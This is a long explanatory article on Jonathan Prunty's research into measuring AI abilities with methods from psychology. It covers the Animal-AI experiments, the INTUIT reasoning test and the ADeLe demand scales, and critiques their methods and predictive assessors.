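# Jonathan Prunty on cognitive-science scales for explaining and predicting AI abilities

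## Who Jonathan Prunty is, and why he tests AI with the methods of psychology

Jonathan Prunty is a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who designs cognitive tests for artificial intelligence systems. He trained in cognitive science, neuroscience and developmental psychology, and his earlier papers are mostly about how people detect faces in a scene and how infants' eyes and pupils respond to happy and angry expressions. After postdoctoral posts at the University of Kent, in cognitive psychology and in the economics of health and social care, he joined the Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. There he aims to track how AI and human abilities compare on common workplace tasks, according to the centre's profile *Jonathan Prunty*. He and 25 co-authors created ADeLe, a method that rates test questions by the mental demands they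 make. He is also first author of INTUIT, a test of everyday reasoning about objects and people, and of a 2026 method for matching AI systems to tasks at work.

### What a test score leaves out

Most comparisons of AI systems rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems. Each question is an item, and the share of items a system gets right is its performance. The trouble is that performance depends on the items as much as on the system: swap in harder questions and the score falls, though the system is the same. What a buyer or a regulator would rather know is the system's ability, meaning what it can do along one cognitive dimension, such as planning or working out what another person believes. (Prunty's own papers mostly call this "capability".)

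Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the difference using a high jumper. An athlete who can jump two metres will clear any bar up to that height and fail above it, so we can predict that she will fail at three metres. We can't predict this from knowing only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because that percentage depends on how high the bars were, and she could score 100% if they were all low or zero if they were all very high.

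The report calls the analogy simplistic. A typical test question draws on several abilities at once, and an AI system's success tends to decline gradually as questions get harder rather than stop at one level of difficulty. But the practical argument still holds. Prunty and his co-authors would rather deploy a weaker system whose failures follow a known pattern than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can put checks where they expect failures. With the unpredictable system, they must either review everything or accept a risk they cannot estimate.

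Even when a question's difficulty is known, a system can answer it correctly without having the ability the question was meant to test. This can happen through contamination, when the test items or close copies of them were in the model's training data. The system may also use a shortcut, which is a superficial feature of the question that happens to correlate with the right answer.

Students of animal behaviour faced this problem more than a century ago. In a 2024 post on the centre's blog, written with feedback from Prunty and other colleagues, Voudouris retells a story from the naturalist George Romanes. In 1892, Romanes described a cat that opened a latched door by hanging from the handle and pressing the thumb-piece. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people (as Romanes suggested), or learned the movements by trial and error. Watching her open the same door again wouldn't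 show which explanation was right, but testing her on a different door might. A cat that understood latches should cope with a slightly altered one, whereas a cat that had learned a fixed routine would probably fail. If she had tied the routine to the door's colour, repainting the door would be enough to make her fail.

Voudouris then applies the same reasoning to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a much-discussed experiment, several models were given a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and a character who reads the label without looking inside. The models correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate, which looks like theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. In a follow-up, the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the models still answered chocolate. Adding blank space to the text could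 also change their answers. These results suggest that the first experiment showed little about theory of mind, but they don't establish which shortcut the models used or whether the story was in their training data.

Voudouris argues that people tend to miss such things because they explain all behaviour in the terms they use for one another, and that a chatbot's fluent replies encourage the habit. Giving an AI system a psychological test made for people also treats it like a person. Prunty and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that these tests are small, that training data probably contains many of them or similar ones, and that their designers assumed the subject would be a human adult. An employer hiring an accountant can assume the candidate knows that a folder still exists once the drawer is shut, but nobody can assume this of an AI system, even one trained on a lot of tax law.

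AI benchmarks contain thousands of items on a wide variety of material, but unlike the small tests, most don't aim at a known ability. Their makers group the items under headings such as "programming" or "question answering" and seldom specify which abilities an item requires, or how much of each.

Researchers outside Cambridge share this diagnosis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also takes its list of abilities from research on human cognition. The DeepMind researchers treat the list as provisional and expect to find processes in AI systems that people do not have. The same worry applies to Prunty's approach. A test organised around human abilities can show where a model falls short of people, but it may have no category for what the model does instead.

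### Language models in an animal laboratory

One way to get past memorised answers is to have an AI system act instead of answer questions. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) did this with three language models. Prunty was the fourth of its six authors. The models acted in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena that researchers built so that AI programs could take versions of laboratory experiments on animals.

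The player in Animal-AI is a ball on a square floor. It earns points by touching green or yellow spheres, and loses them by touching red ones and as time passes. The full collection has 900 tasks in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. In level 1 the player has to reach food. Level 3 adds walls, ramps and tunnels. By level 8 the player has to keep track of things that have gone out of sight, and in level 10 it has to understand cause and effect, including how to use tools. Mecattaf and colleagues used 40 tasks, four from each level, because 59 children aged six to ten had played the same 40 in an earlier study.

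The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none specially trained for the arena. At each turn, the model received a picture of the scene and its current score, and replied with a short script built from three commands: "Go" to move, "Turn" to rotate, and "Think" to reason in words before acting. Each model attempted each task three times.

The models managed some of the tasks in levels 1 and 2, a few in levels 5, 6 and 8, and almost none elsewhere. The children did better at every level. The ten best entrants to a 2019 competition in the same arena also beat the models on the easier levels, and no model beat them on any level. But those programs had trained in Animal-AI and the children had not, so the children are the fairer comparison. The children had, however, seen a two-minute introductory video, so in a second experiment the researchers gave the models a rough equivalent,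 a worked example with pictures, and tried the first three levels again. This made no consistent difference: GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude improved on one level and got worse by the same amount on another.

A lack of physical common sense probably explains less of the gap between the models and the children than the headline comparison suggests. A child could adjust course at every moment, but a model had to script a movement in advance and saw only one still image after it was over, so a half-turn could carry it past the sphere it had to find. The models often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed and had to try again, with a limit of 30 scripts per task. The children also played all 40 tasks in one run and could learn as they went, while the models carried nothing over from one task to the next. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that on some tasks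 the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the difficulty the task was meant to measure.

That matters most for the hard levels, because a system that cannot reliably drive to a sphere in plain view cannot show whether it remembers a hidden one. Near-zero scores at level 8 are therefore poor evidence about memory for hidden objects. The study does establish the narrower point that these three models, with these controls, could not turn their knowledge of the physical world into competent action.

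Later evidence is mixed, and none of it repeats the comparison with children. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli (2026) had a newer model control a real mobile robot, again without training it for the task. Over several trials, it kept track of where objects were for a short time after they left the camera's view, and once it drove into an object and then reversed to look at the result. This is more than one would expect from the 2024 results, but Spinelli presents the work as exploratory. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), however, finds systematic errors even in basic physical reasoning. The studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence about the generation of models that Mecattaf and colleagues tested than about current models.

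### INTUIT: the same story with one detail changed

Prunty's own test returns to language, where models are strongest and poor steering can't explain their failures. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues presented *INTUIT* (the Intuitive Theory Use and Inference Test) at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. Each item is a short story with a question and four possible answers. The questions cover intuitive physics, such as whether something will break or where it will end up, and intuitive psychology, such as what someone thinks, wants or feels.

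The central device is a matched pair of stories, which makes routine use of the same idea as the cat's second door. In one version, somebody gently places a glass ornament on a surface, and in the other, the ornament drops. Nearly everything else stays the same, including the four answers, but the right answer changes. Both versions require knowing that glass is fragile, but only the second requires inferring that the ornament will break. If a model does well on the first version (the control) and badly on the second, neither poor general reading ability nor a bias toward one of the answers can explain the difference.

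Experts wrote the story templates by hand, without a language model. A program called VIGNET then fills them in, varying names, places and objects, so a glass ornament might become a china teacup. VIGNET can produce a new battery each time, so a model trained on an old battery would not have been trained on the exact items in the next. VIGNET also sets the difficulty. The easiest version of the story states that the ornament was very fragile, and the hardest includes an irrelevant thought about buying a saucepan.

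Some stories need two inferences. Whether the ornament breaks depends on how it lands, and whether its owner is upset depends on how much it was worth. Each of these details has two variants, so the story has four versions, and each of the four answers fits exactly one of them.

A wrong answer could still have a mundane cause, so every story also comes with three kinds of prerequisite question. The first checks comprehension (which object did the story mention?), and the second checks background knowledge (which of these objects is fragile?). The third concerns something the story doesn't give, such as a character's birthday, and the correct response is that there is not enough information. Each template yields twelve questions: six prerequisites, two versions of the one-inference story and four of the two-inference story. With four levels of difficulty, five sets of names and objects, and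 24 templates, that makes 5,760 items.

The researchers gave the whole battery to four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and o3-mini, which works through a problem in steps before answering. For comparison, they recruited 147 adults online. Each adult answered only part of the battery, with 53 given one-inference stories and 94 given two-inference stories. The researchers left out the prerequisites, which they assumed adults would find too easy.

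All four models scored 96% on comprehension, but their scores on background knowledge ranged from 77% for o3-mini down to 59% for GPT-4o. Prunty and his co-authors call it surprising that GPT-4o, the largest of the four, scored lowest. The prerequisites are meant to separate failures of reasoning from failures of knowledge, so when a model misses four knowledge checks in ten, some of its later mistakes could come from either.

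On the one-inference stories, people were right about 86% of the time in the control version and did about as well when the story required the inference. GPT-4o scored close to people on the controls but fell behind when it had to infer something, and its overall score was roughly three percentage points lower than theirs. GPT-4o-mini scored lower on the controls and dropped a further 12 points on the inference versions. The other two models trailed people by a similar margin on both versions.

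The kind of inference made a large difference. Relative to people, every model lost 10 to 25 points on stories about what an object is for or can do and 10 to 28 points on stories about what somebody intends, but the models gained 7 to 15 points on stories about feelings. Within intuitive psychology, they were relatively good at feelings and poor at intentions, so the results don't split simply into understanding people and failing to understand things. A single score for "social reasoning" would have hidden this difference.

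AI's best result seems to be on the two-inference stories, where GPT-4o matched people overall. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's statistical model shows how this tie arose. The figures below are estimated percentages of correct answers for stories with no hints or distracting text. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the story requires | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | o3-mini |
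|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither inference (control) | 70 | 82 | 70 | 62 | 71 |
| First inference only | 61 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 72 |
| Second inference only | 64 | 61 | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| Both inferences | 52 | 55 | 40 | 53 | 45 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's advantage is in the top row, which required no inference. In the other three rows it is within about three points of people, sometimes above and sometimes below. The rows suggest that GPT-4o reads controls more carefully than people and reasons about equally well. An average over all four would support the claim about reasoning but hide the difference on controls. The smaller models did much worse when only the second inference mattered, and GPT-4o-mini fell almost to the level of guessing. People did not do very well either. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the format made the task harder, because the right answer could depend on a few words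 about whether someone was watching or looking away. They think people might do better with pictures or video.

In a follow-up, the researchers altered the spacing, spelling and capitalization of the text. Doubling many of the spaces lowered GPT-4o's score by about one point at most. Spelling mistakes lowered it by six points at the heaviest setting, and stray capital letters by five. The two smaller GPT models lost about another 11 points with the stray capitals. None of these changes alters what happens in the story, so the drop suggests that the models' success depended partly on the surface form of the text. But the researchers didn't test people on the altered versions. Some people would presumably have done worse too, and without their scores the drop can't be called a weakness specific to AI.

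INTUIT is also limited to text and multiple choice, a format in which a model may still find unintended cues. Prunty and his co-authors therefore think their results are an upper bound, and that the models would do worse in more natural settings. They may be right, but as in the Animal-AI study, part of such a decline could come from the controls or the camera.

The larger limit is that all the models in both studies have since been superseded, so neither set of scores should stand for what AI can do now. The 2026 workplace report is the nearest thing to an update. For it, Prunty and colleagues tested six systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano, on about 19,500 items from many benchmarks, 995 of them from INTUIT. Social cognition was one of the strongest areas for all six. Tracking unseen objects and reasoning about how objects and actions produce results were among the weakest,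 even for the most capable system. These results fit INTUIT's findings on feelings and on object function. They cannot confirm the weakness on intentions, because the newer analysis combines beliefs, desires and emotions into one dimension, and INTUIT supplied only about a twentieth of the items.

The method changed between the two papers because experts take a long time to write matched stories, and 24 templates cover a small part of what an AI system might have to do. The 2026 report concludes that hand-built batteries of this kind cannot match the pace and scale organisations need. ADeLe instead starts with thousands of existing benchmark items and works out what each one demands.

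## How the ADeLe scales rate test questions and AI models

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates questions from any benchmark on a common set of scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026. Lexin Zhou is the first author and Prunty is the tenth of 26. Five of the authors, not including Prunty, checked the scales by rating questions by hand.

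### The scales

The scales are based on an earlier list of abilities that drew on human psychology, research on animal minds and AI. Zhou and colleagues kept the abilities that apply to text, which meant dropping hearing, and split some of the broad ones. For example, they divided language into two scales because many questions require understanding a passage but hardly any writing. They also added knowledge to the list, along with two features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability.

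| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; natural sciences; applied sciences, such as medicine and law; formal sciences, such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities |
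| Other demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or something like it, is to have already appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests. A low rating therefore signals possible contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten easy sums are no harder than one, but if an exam gives credit only when all ten are right, more people will fail because there are more chances to slip.

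Unguessability, a measure separate from the 18 scales, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, so a multiple-choice question with four options has an unguessability of 75%.

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes the demand in general and then explains each level from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three example questions per level. Level 5 also covers anything harder. In the Sally-Anne story, a test of whether someone understands false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for modelling other minds, because the answer depends on Sally not having seen the move, and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An abstract puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.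 A question's ratings on all the scales make up its demand profile.

### From ratings to an ability

The researchers took their questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which they found mostly through the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences. They looked for benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75%, and for questions with answers that a program could check. After removing questions that looked faulty or hard to grade, they had 16,108 left.

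GPT-4o then rated every item on every scale, writing out its reasoning before giving a whole number, for a total of 289,944 ratings. The human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that pace, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the full set.

To profile a model, Zhou and colleagues run it on the whole collection and plot how its success rate falls as the demand level rises on each scale. But most items draw on several abilities. One medical question, for example, requires only level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 for knowledge of applied science, so a model that gets it wrong more likely lacks the knowledge. At each level of a scale, they therefore count only the items on which no other demand is higher, which excludes the medical question from the curve for identifying relevant information.

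They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, s is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Ability is therefore the demand level at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. A model with an ability of 4 will get about half of the level-4 items wrong, so anyone who needs reliable answers should look for a good margin between the ability and the demand. (In practice the researchers calculate the area under the curve, which gives almost the same number provided that the model succeeds on nearly all the easiest items.)

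In the worked example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on 3,785 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. Repeating the test's 699 level-5 items 500 times would pull the model's average below 40%. The ability estimate would stay at 4.3, because the model's success rate at level 5 would not change and the fit gives equal weight to every level with enough items, however many it has.

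Repeated items are as hard for the model as the originals, but new level-5 items would leave its ability score unchanged only if they were about as hard for it as the old ones. That depends on how well the rubric captures what makes a question hard.

ADeLe's curves come from item response theory, the standard way of separating ability from difficulty in educational testing. The theory is usually used to estimate both together from a table of many people's right and wrong answers. An item is rated hard if many people fail it, and a person is rated able if they succeed on hard items. Both estimates may change if a different group takes the test. This is tolerable with human adults, since one large sample is much like another, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

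Factor analysis, a related technique, has already had this problem. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues describe one analysis of language models that found three underlying abilities and another, only months later, that found one. They think the results most likely differed because the studies sampled different models. ADeLe avoids this problem because it takes question difficulty from the rubric, so a model's ability score depends on its own answers and not on which other models the researchers tested.

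### What benchmarks measure

Once items have demand profiles, researchers can check whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. Many of the 20 benchmarks did poorly on this check. One, drawn from civil service examinations, is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could mean weak logic or any of several other weaknesses. TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason do test reasoning about time, but their items cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't show where a model begins to fail.

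In their Nature supplement, Zhou and colleagues apply the same check to the dispute over whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a popular set of mathematical word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could use these results to argue either that the model reasons or that it doesn't. The easy half of OlymMATH is mostly rated around level 3 for reasoning, and more of the hard half is rated level 4. The model's ability is close to these levels, where its curve is steepest, so a modest rise in demand lowers its score sharply.

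The ratings also weaken some popular evidence that models reason well. Most items in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that companies often cite, are at level 2 or 3 for reasoning, so a high score shows only middling ability. Models did worse on a version of another olympiad benchmark, RIMO, that required written proofs, and its makers blamed weak mathematical reasoning. But the proofs also required more comprehension and much more written expression, and the makers had graded them differently.

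I find this the most immediately useful part of ADeLe, because it needs no model to be run.

 Anyone choosing a benchmark can look at its profile first and discard it if it tests the wrong things.

### What the model profiles show

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama 3 family and four small ones from DeepSeek. The newest were released in December 2024 and January 2025, so the profiled models are now about two years old.

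Larger models had more knowledge, and size was the main factor. Small models trained on a larger model's output (distillation) had clear gaps in knowledge. The gains from size shrank among the largest models. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest on nearly every scale.

OpenAI's o1 models and the DeepSeek models are trained to reason through a problem at length before answering, a process known as chain-of-thought. They did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also on identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Even the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed these gains.

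The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chain-of-thought. The researchers told the other models to reason step by step too, but limited their output to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from this higher limit. The two groups also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training.

The social result is the shakiest because it rests on only about 300 items, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution. Some of those items are also odd tests of social understanding. In one, the public will believe rumours about a celebrity if she stays silent, but the rumours will spread further if she denies them, and the test-taker has to choose which of four statements must be true. Both GPT-4o and the human raters put this item at level 5 for modelling other minds, but it looks a lot like a logic question.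 A model that had improved at logic could therefore seem to have improved at understanding people. INTUIT also gives the social result little support, since the reasoning model o3-mini trailed the larger GPT-4o on its one-inference stories.

The closest equivalent for 2026 models is the set of six profiles by Prunty and colleagues. They use new rubrics and eight merged dimensions, so their numbers are not comparable with ADeLe's.

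### Can an AI rate a test that AI takes?

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. If it fails to notice what makes a question hard, it may rate the question too low and then answer it incorrectly, which would distort both the scale and the profile.

The main defence of GPT-4o's ratings is a comparison with human ratings. For each scale, the five human raters shared a sample of 50 items, with three people rating each item. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with r_WG, which is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86.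 GPT-4o's lowest agreement on any scale was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

The preprint's table and the Nature supplement both give the 0.86 as r_WG. However, one passage in the preprint calls it a Spearman correlation, which would measure how similarly GPT-4o and the people ranked the items.

This is good agreement, but the raters were among the paper's authors, so the figures don't show that outsiders would read the rubrics in the same way. Raters can also easily agree that a question requires none of an ability. For modelling other minds, GPT-4o and the people agreed on a rating of 0 for about half of the sampled items, which leaves few for judging agreement at the higher levels.

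In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also tried other AI raters. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did, at 0.83, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74. The results therefore don't depend on GPT-4o, though a blind spot common to all language models could still affect them.

The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from the human ones. The correlation was close to zero on average (−0.06), but ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied-science knowledge. With about 50 items per scale, much of this spread could be chance. The test makes a general bias unlikely but doesn't rule out bias on particular scales.

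In reply to the objection, Prunty and colleagues argue that a model rating items applies a rubric containing the judgement of human experts, whereas a model under test has to solve the items. They say this partly mitigates the concern, which seems right. Recognising that a question requires advanced chemistry is easier than answering it. But the same model can both rate and solve items, as GPT-4o did in ADeLe and Gemini 3 Flash did in the 2026 report, and misunderstanding a question would then affect both its rating and its answer.

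The separation also doesn't cover GPT-4o's other uses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together graded the models' answers, and a manual check of 100 grades found 98% correct. More worryingly, GPT-4o helped decide which items to keep. The researchers removed items whose official answers it judged surely wrong. A person who reviewed 50 of these agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. Some of the official answers may have been right and the questions too hard for GPT-4o, in which case the screening removed items that would have lowered its profile. Using a model outside the test for this step would be an easy improvement.

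### How absolute are the scales?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as absolute. In one sense they are, because adding another model to the study does not change the other models' ability scores. The stronger claim is that the levels have a fixed meaning, so that level 4 on one scale is comparable to level 4 on another and twice as demanding as level 2.

To do this, the researchers used a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l. Everyone should be able to answer a question at level 1, one person in ten at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 5. The rule fits some of their own examples badly. The Sally-Anne test is rated level 4, which implies that only one person in a thousand can pass it, but most children pass it by about the age of five. It is also implausible that only one person in 10,000 could answer the question about the celebrity.

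In later work, Prunty and colleagues don't assume that their levels match fixed shares of the population, or that a 4 means the same on every scale. They also space the levels differently, multiplying the difficulty by about 2.7 at each step, so level 4 is about seven times as demanding as level 2. Neither spacing is obviously wrong, which suggests that the numbers are better for ranking questions by difficulty than for measuring how many times harder one is than another.

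Even scoring a system independently of other models is difficult. In simulations, the 2026 method could recover the shape of a system's profile from that system's results alone, but not its overall level. The estimated level had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true level. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the calculation used a common baseline across systems.

The ADeLe scales are weakest at level 5 and above, where the collection has very few good items. The best models still succeeded on a fair share of these, so their curves cross the 50% mark beyond the last level with any data, and some abilities come out above 5. To fit such a curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. This has little effect on models that already fail most items by level 5, but a large effect on the reported abilities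 of the strongest models.

This problem grows as models improve. o1 already answered 84% of the whole collection correctly, and a more capable model would leave fewer failures to estimate a curve from. The researchers propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set that would divide the current level 5 into levels 5 to 10, along with harder items to fill those levels. Old profiles should remain roughly valid, since weaker models would fail most of the new items.

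## Predicting success on new tasks, and what that offers safety and regulation

ADeLe rates questions' demands and models' abilities on the same scales, so anyone with both profiles can compare them to predict whether a model will succeed. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Three of the abilities exceed the demands, but the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. The model will probably fail, and the comparison shows that the second ability is too low. The model would probably succeed if that ability rose to 5, or if an easier version of the question demanded only level 1 of it.

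### Turning profiles into probabilities

In the Nature supplement, Zhou and colleagues try to do this comparison with a simple formula. For each scale, it takes the S-shaped ability curve with the steepness s set to 1, and reads off the chance of success, p, at the question's demand level. In the toy case, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The harder step is combining them. If the weakest ability settles the matter, the model has a 12% chance, which fits the verdict of failure. An ordinary average gives 67% and would predict success. The researchers tried three kinds of average, and the one that worked best leans somewhat toward the low values:

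P(success) = ((p₁^r + … + pₙ^r) / n)^(1/r), with r = 0.25

In the toy case, this formula gives 57% (leaving out an extra term for lucky guesses), so it also narrowly predicts success. With all 18 scales in the average, falling short on one ability would matter even less. The formula may still rank questions sensibly from easy to hard, but its percentages should be read with caution.

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues instead train an assessor, a separate model that estimates how likely an AI system is to get a particular item right. Their assessor is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The forest takes an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability as input, and averages the trees' outputs into a probability. Each of the 15 language models has its own assessor, trained on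 that model's record of right and wrong answers.

The assessor doesn't use the model's ability profile, so it can learn patterns that the profile leaves out, such as two moderate demands making a question harder together than either would alone. But it also means ADeLe's explanations and its best predictions come from different tools. If the assessor predicts a 30% chance of success on a question, someone has to consult the profile to find a likely reason.

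### Two ways to score a prediction

The first measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the assessor gave a randomly chosen item that the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the assessor ranked every success above every failure.

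AUROC depends only on the ranking, so an assessor that halved all its probabilities would keep the same score. Calibration error measures how closely the probabilities match actual success rates. The researchers sort the predictions into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compare the average prediction in each band with the share of items the model got right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more items. An error of 0.04 means the probabilities are off by about four percentage points on average.

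A useful assessor has to be well calibrated and also distinguish the items a model will get right from those it will fail. GPT-4o answered 71% of the collection correctly, so someone who predicted a 71% chance of success for every item would be well calibrated on that collection but could not tell which items GPT-4o would fail, and their AUROC would be 0.5.

People easily confuse AUROC with accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Microsoft helped develop the method, and its announcement, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure almost certainly comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which was measured on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.852.

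### How well the assessors did

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that work directly from a question's text. One averages the question's word embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word, and feeds the average to a random forest. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

The researchers tested all three on familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks. For the familiar tasks, the assessor had trained on other items from the same tasks. For the second test, the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, and for the third they left out whole benchmarks, so these items were out of distribution. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models. Each cell shows AUROC, then calibration error.

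| Test | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84; 0.01 | 0.84; 0.04 | 0.81; 0.03 |
| Held-out tasks | 0.81; 0.02 | 0.79; 0.08 | 0.74; 0.05 |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.75; 0.04 | larger drop | larger drop |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor only matches the fine-tuned Llama on AUROC, though in the preprint the Llama is ahead for ten of the 15 individual models. The demand-based assessor has lower calibration error, but Zhou and colleagues don't describe separately recalibrating the fine-tuned model, a routine step that might have closed much of the gap.

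The case for demand levels is stronger on held-out tasks, where they predict success better than fine-tuning does for 13 of the 15 models. The lead averages only about 0.02, but it is larger for o1 (0.81 against 0.76). We would expect this if the fine-tuned model had partly learned to recognise particular tasks by their wording, which doesn't help on unseen tasks.

The demand-based assessor also trains faster, taking about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. These times exclude rating the items, which the researchers do once for the collection and anyone using the assessor must do for each new question.

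The fall to 0.75 on new benchmarks matters most for practical use, where questions seldom come from a benchmark in the training set. Zhou and colleagues report that the reasoning models lost between 0.05 and 0.11 of AUROC, and the others between 0.01 and 0.06. They give two explanations. The 20 benchmarks make quite different demands, so leaving one out can remove a whole region of the scales from the training data. There are also few very hard items, so the assessors have few clear failures by the strongest models to learn from.

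The second explanation fits the larger loss for reasoning models, since three of them were among the most capable models tested. The authors suggest that broader training data could make predictions on new benchmarks as accurate as those on familiar tasks. This is plausible but still a hypothesis.

### What the assessor relies on

Some of the predictive power has little to do with cognitive ability. Zhou and colleagues tested an assessor given only a question's atypicality, volume and unguessability (how unusual, long and hard to guess it is). It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on held-out tasks and 0.64 on held-out benchmarks. But an assessor without those three scales did nearly as well as the full one, at 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73, so the cognitive and knowledge scales also provide plenty of predictive information.

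The method can predict well without all 18 scales. An assessor with the six most informative measures scored 0.74 on held-out benchmarks, almost the same as with the full set. The most informative measure was the demand for knowing what one does and doesn't know, followed by unguessability. Modelling other minds came last, though few items in the collection demand much of it. The full set seems useful mainly for giving more detailed explanations, and perhaps for covering future tasks that depend on abilities these benchmarks rarely test.

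With ADeLe ratings, the simple formula from the toy case had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11. Its AUROC was 0.70 with ratings from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, and 0.67 with ratings from a list of common uses of AI. These comparisons are good evidence that the ADeLe scales capture more than a general impression of difficulty.

No assessor of this kind could reach a perfect score of 1, because models sometimes guess correctly or give different answers to the same question, and the graders and raters make mistakes. A model may also respond differently to two wordings with identical demand levels, as with the stray capital letters in INTUIT.

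### Why predictable failure can matter more than a high average

Predictions like these are relevant to Prunty and colleagues' preference for a weaker system that fails predictably. With such a system, people can limit their checks to the cases where they expect it to fail.

Suppose that two systems each process 1,000 insurance claims. The first makes 50 errors with no pattern. The second makes 100, but 95 of them are among the 200 claims that demand the most reasoning. A careful reviewer with time to check 200 claims from each system would catch about ten of the first system's errors and leave 40. The reviewer could catch 95 of the second system's errors by checking the most demanding claims, which would leave only five.

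The example assumes more accurate prediction than ADeLe has achieved. Sorting the second system's claims into those two groups corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the assessors on new benchmarks. At 0.75, more errors would end up in the group that nobody checks. The argument also assumes that a reviewer can recognise an error, which becomes less likely as AI systems take on work that few people can do. Even five mistakes in a thousand may be too many where one could be disastrous.

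Without a formal prediction, people often rely on intuition, which seems to be poor. Prunty and colleagues point out that AI systems have "jagged" profiles, with strengths and weaknesses that don't go together as they do in people. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlini in which people were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 could be a real improvement on intuition.

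### Proposed uses, from choosing a model to auditing one

Zhou and colleagues propose using assessors to choose a model for each query. A program would rate the query's demands, get a prediction from each model's assessor and send the query to the model most likely to succeed, allowing for price and speed. The reported AUROC scores don't test this directly, because they measure how well an assessor ranks questions for a single model, not how well assessors can be used to compare models on the same question. Zhou and colleagues say only that it is "conceivable" that the good results would carry over.

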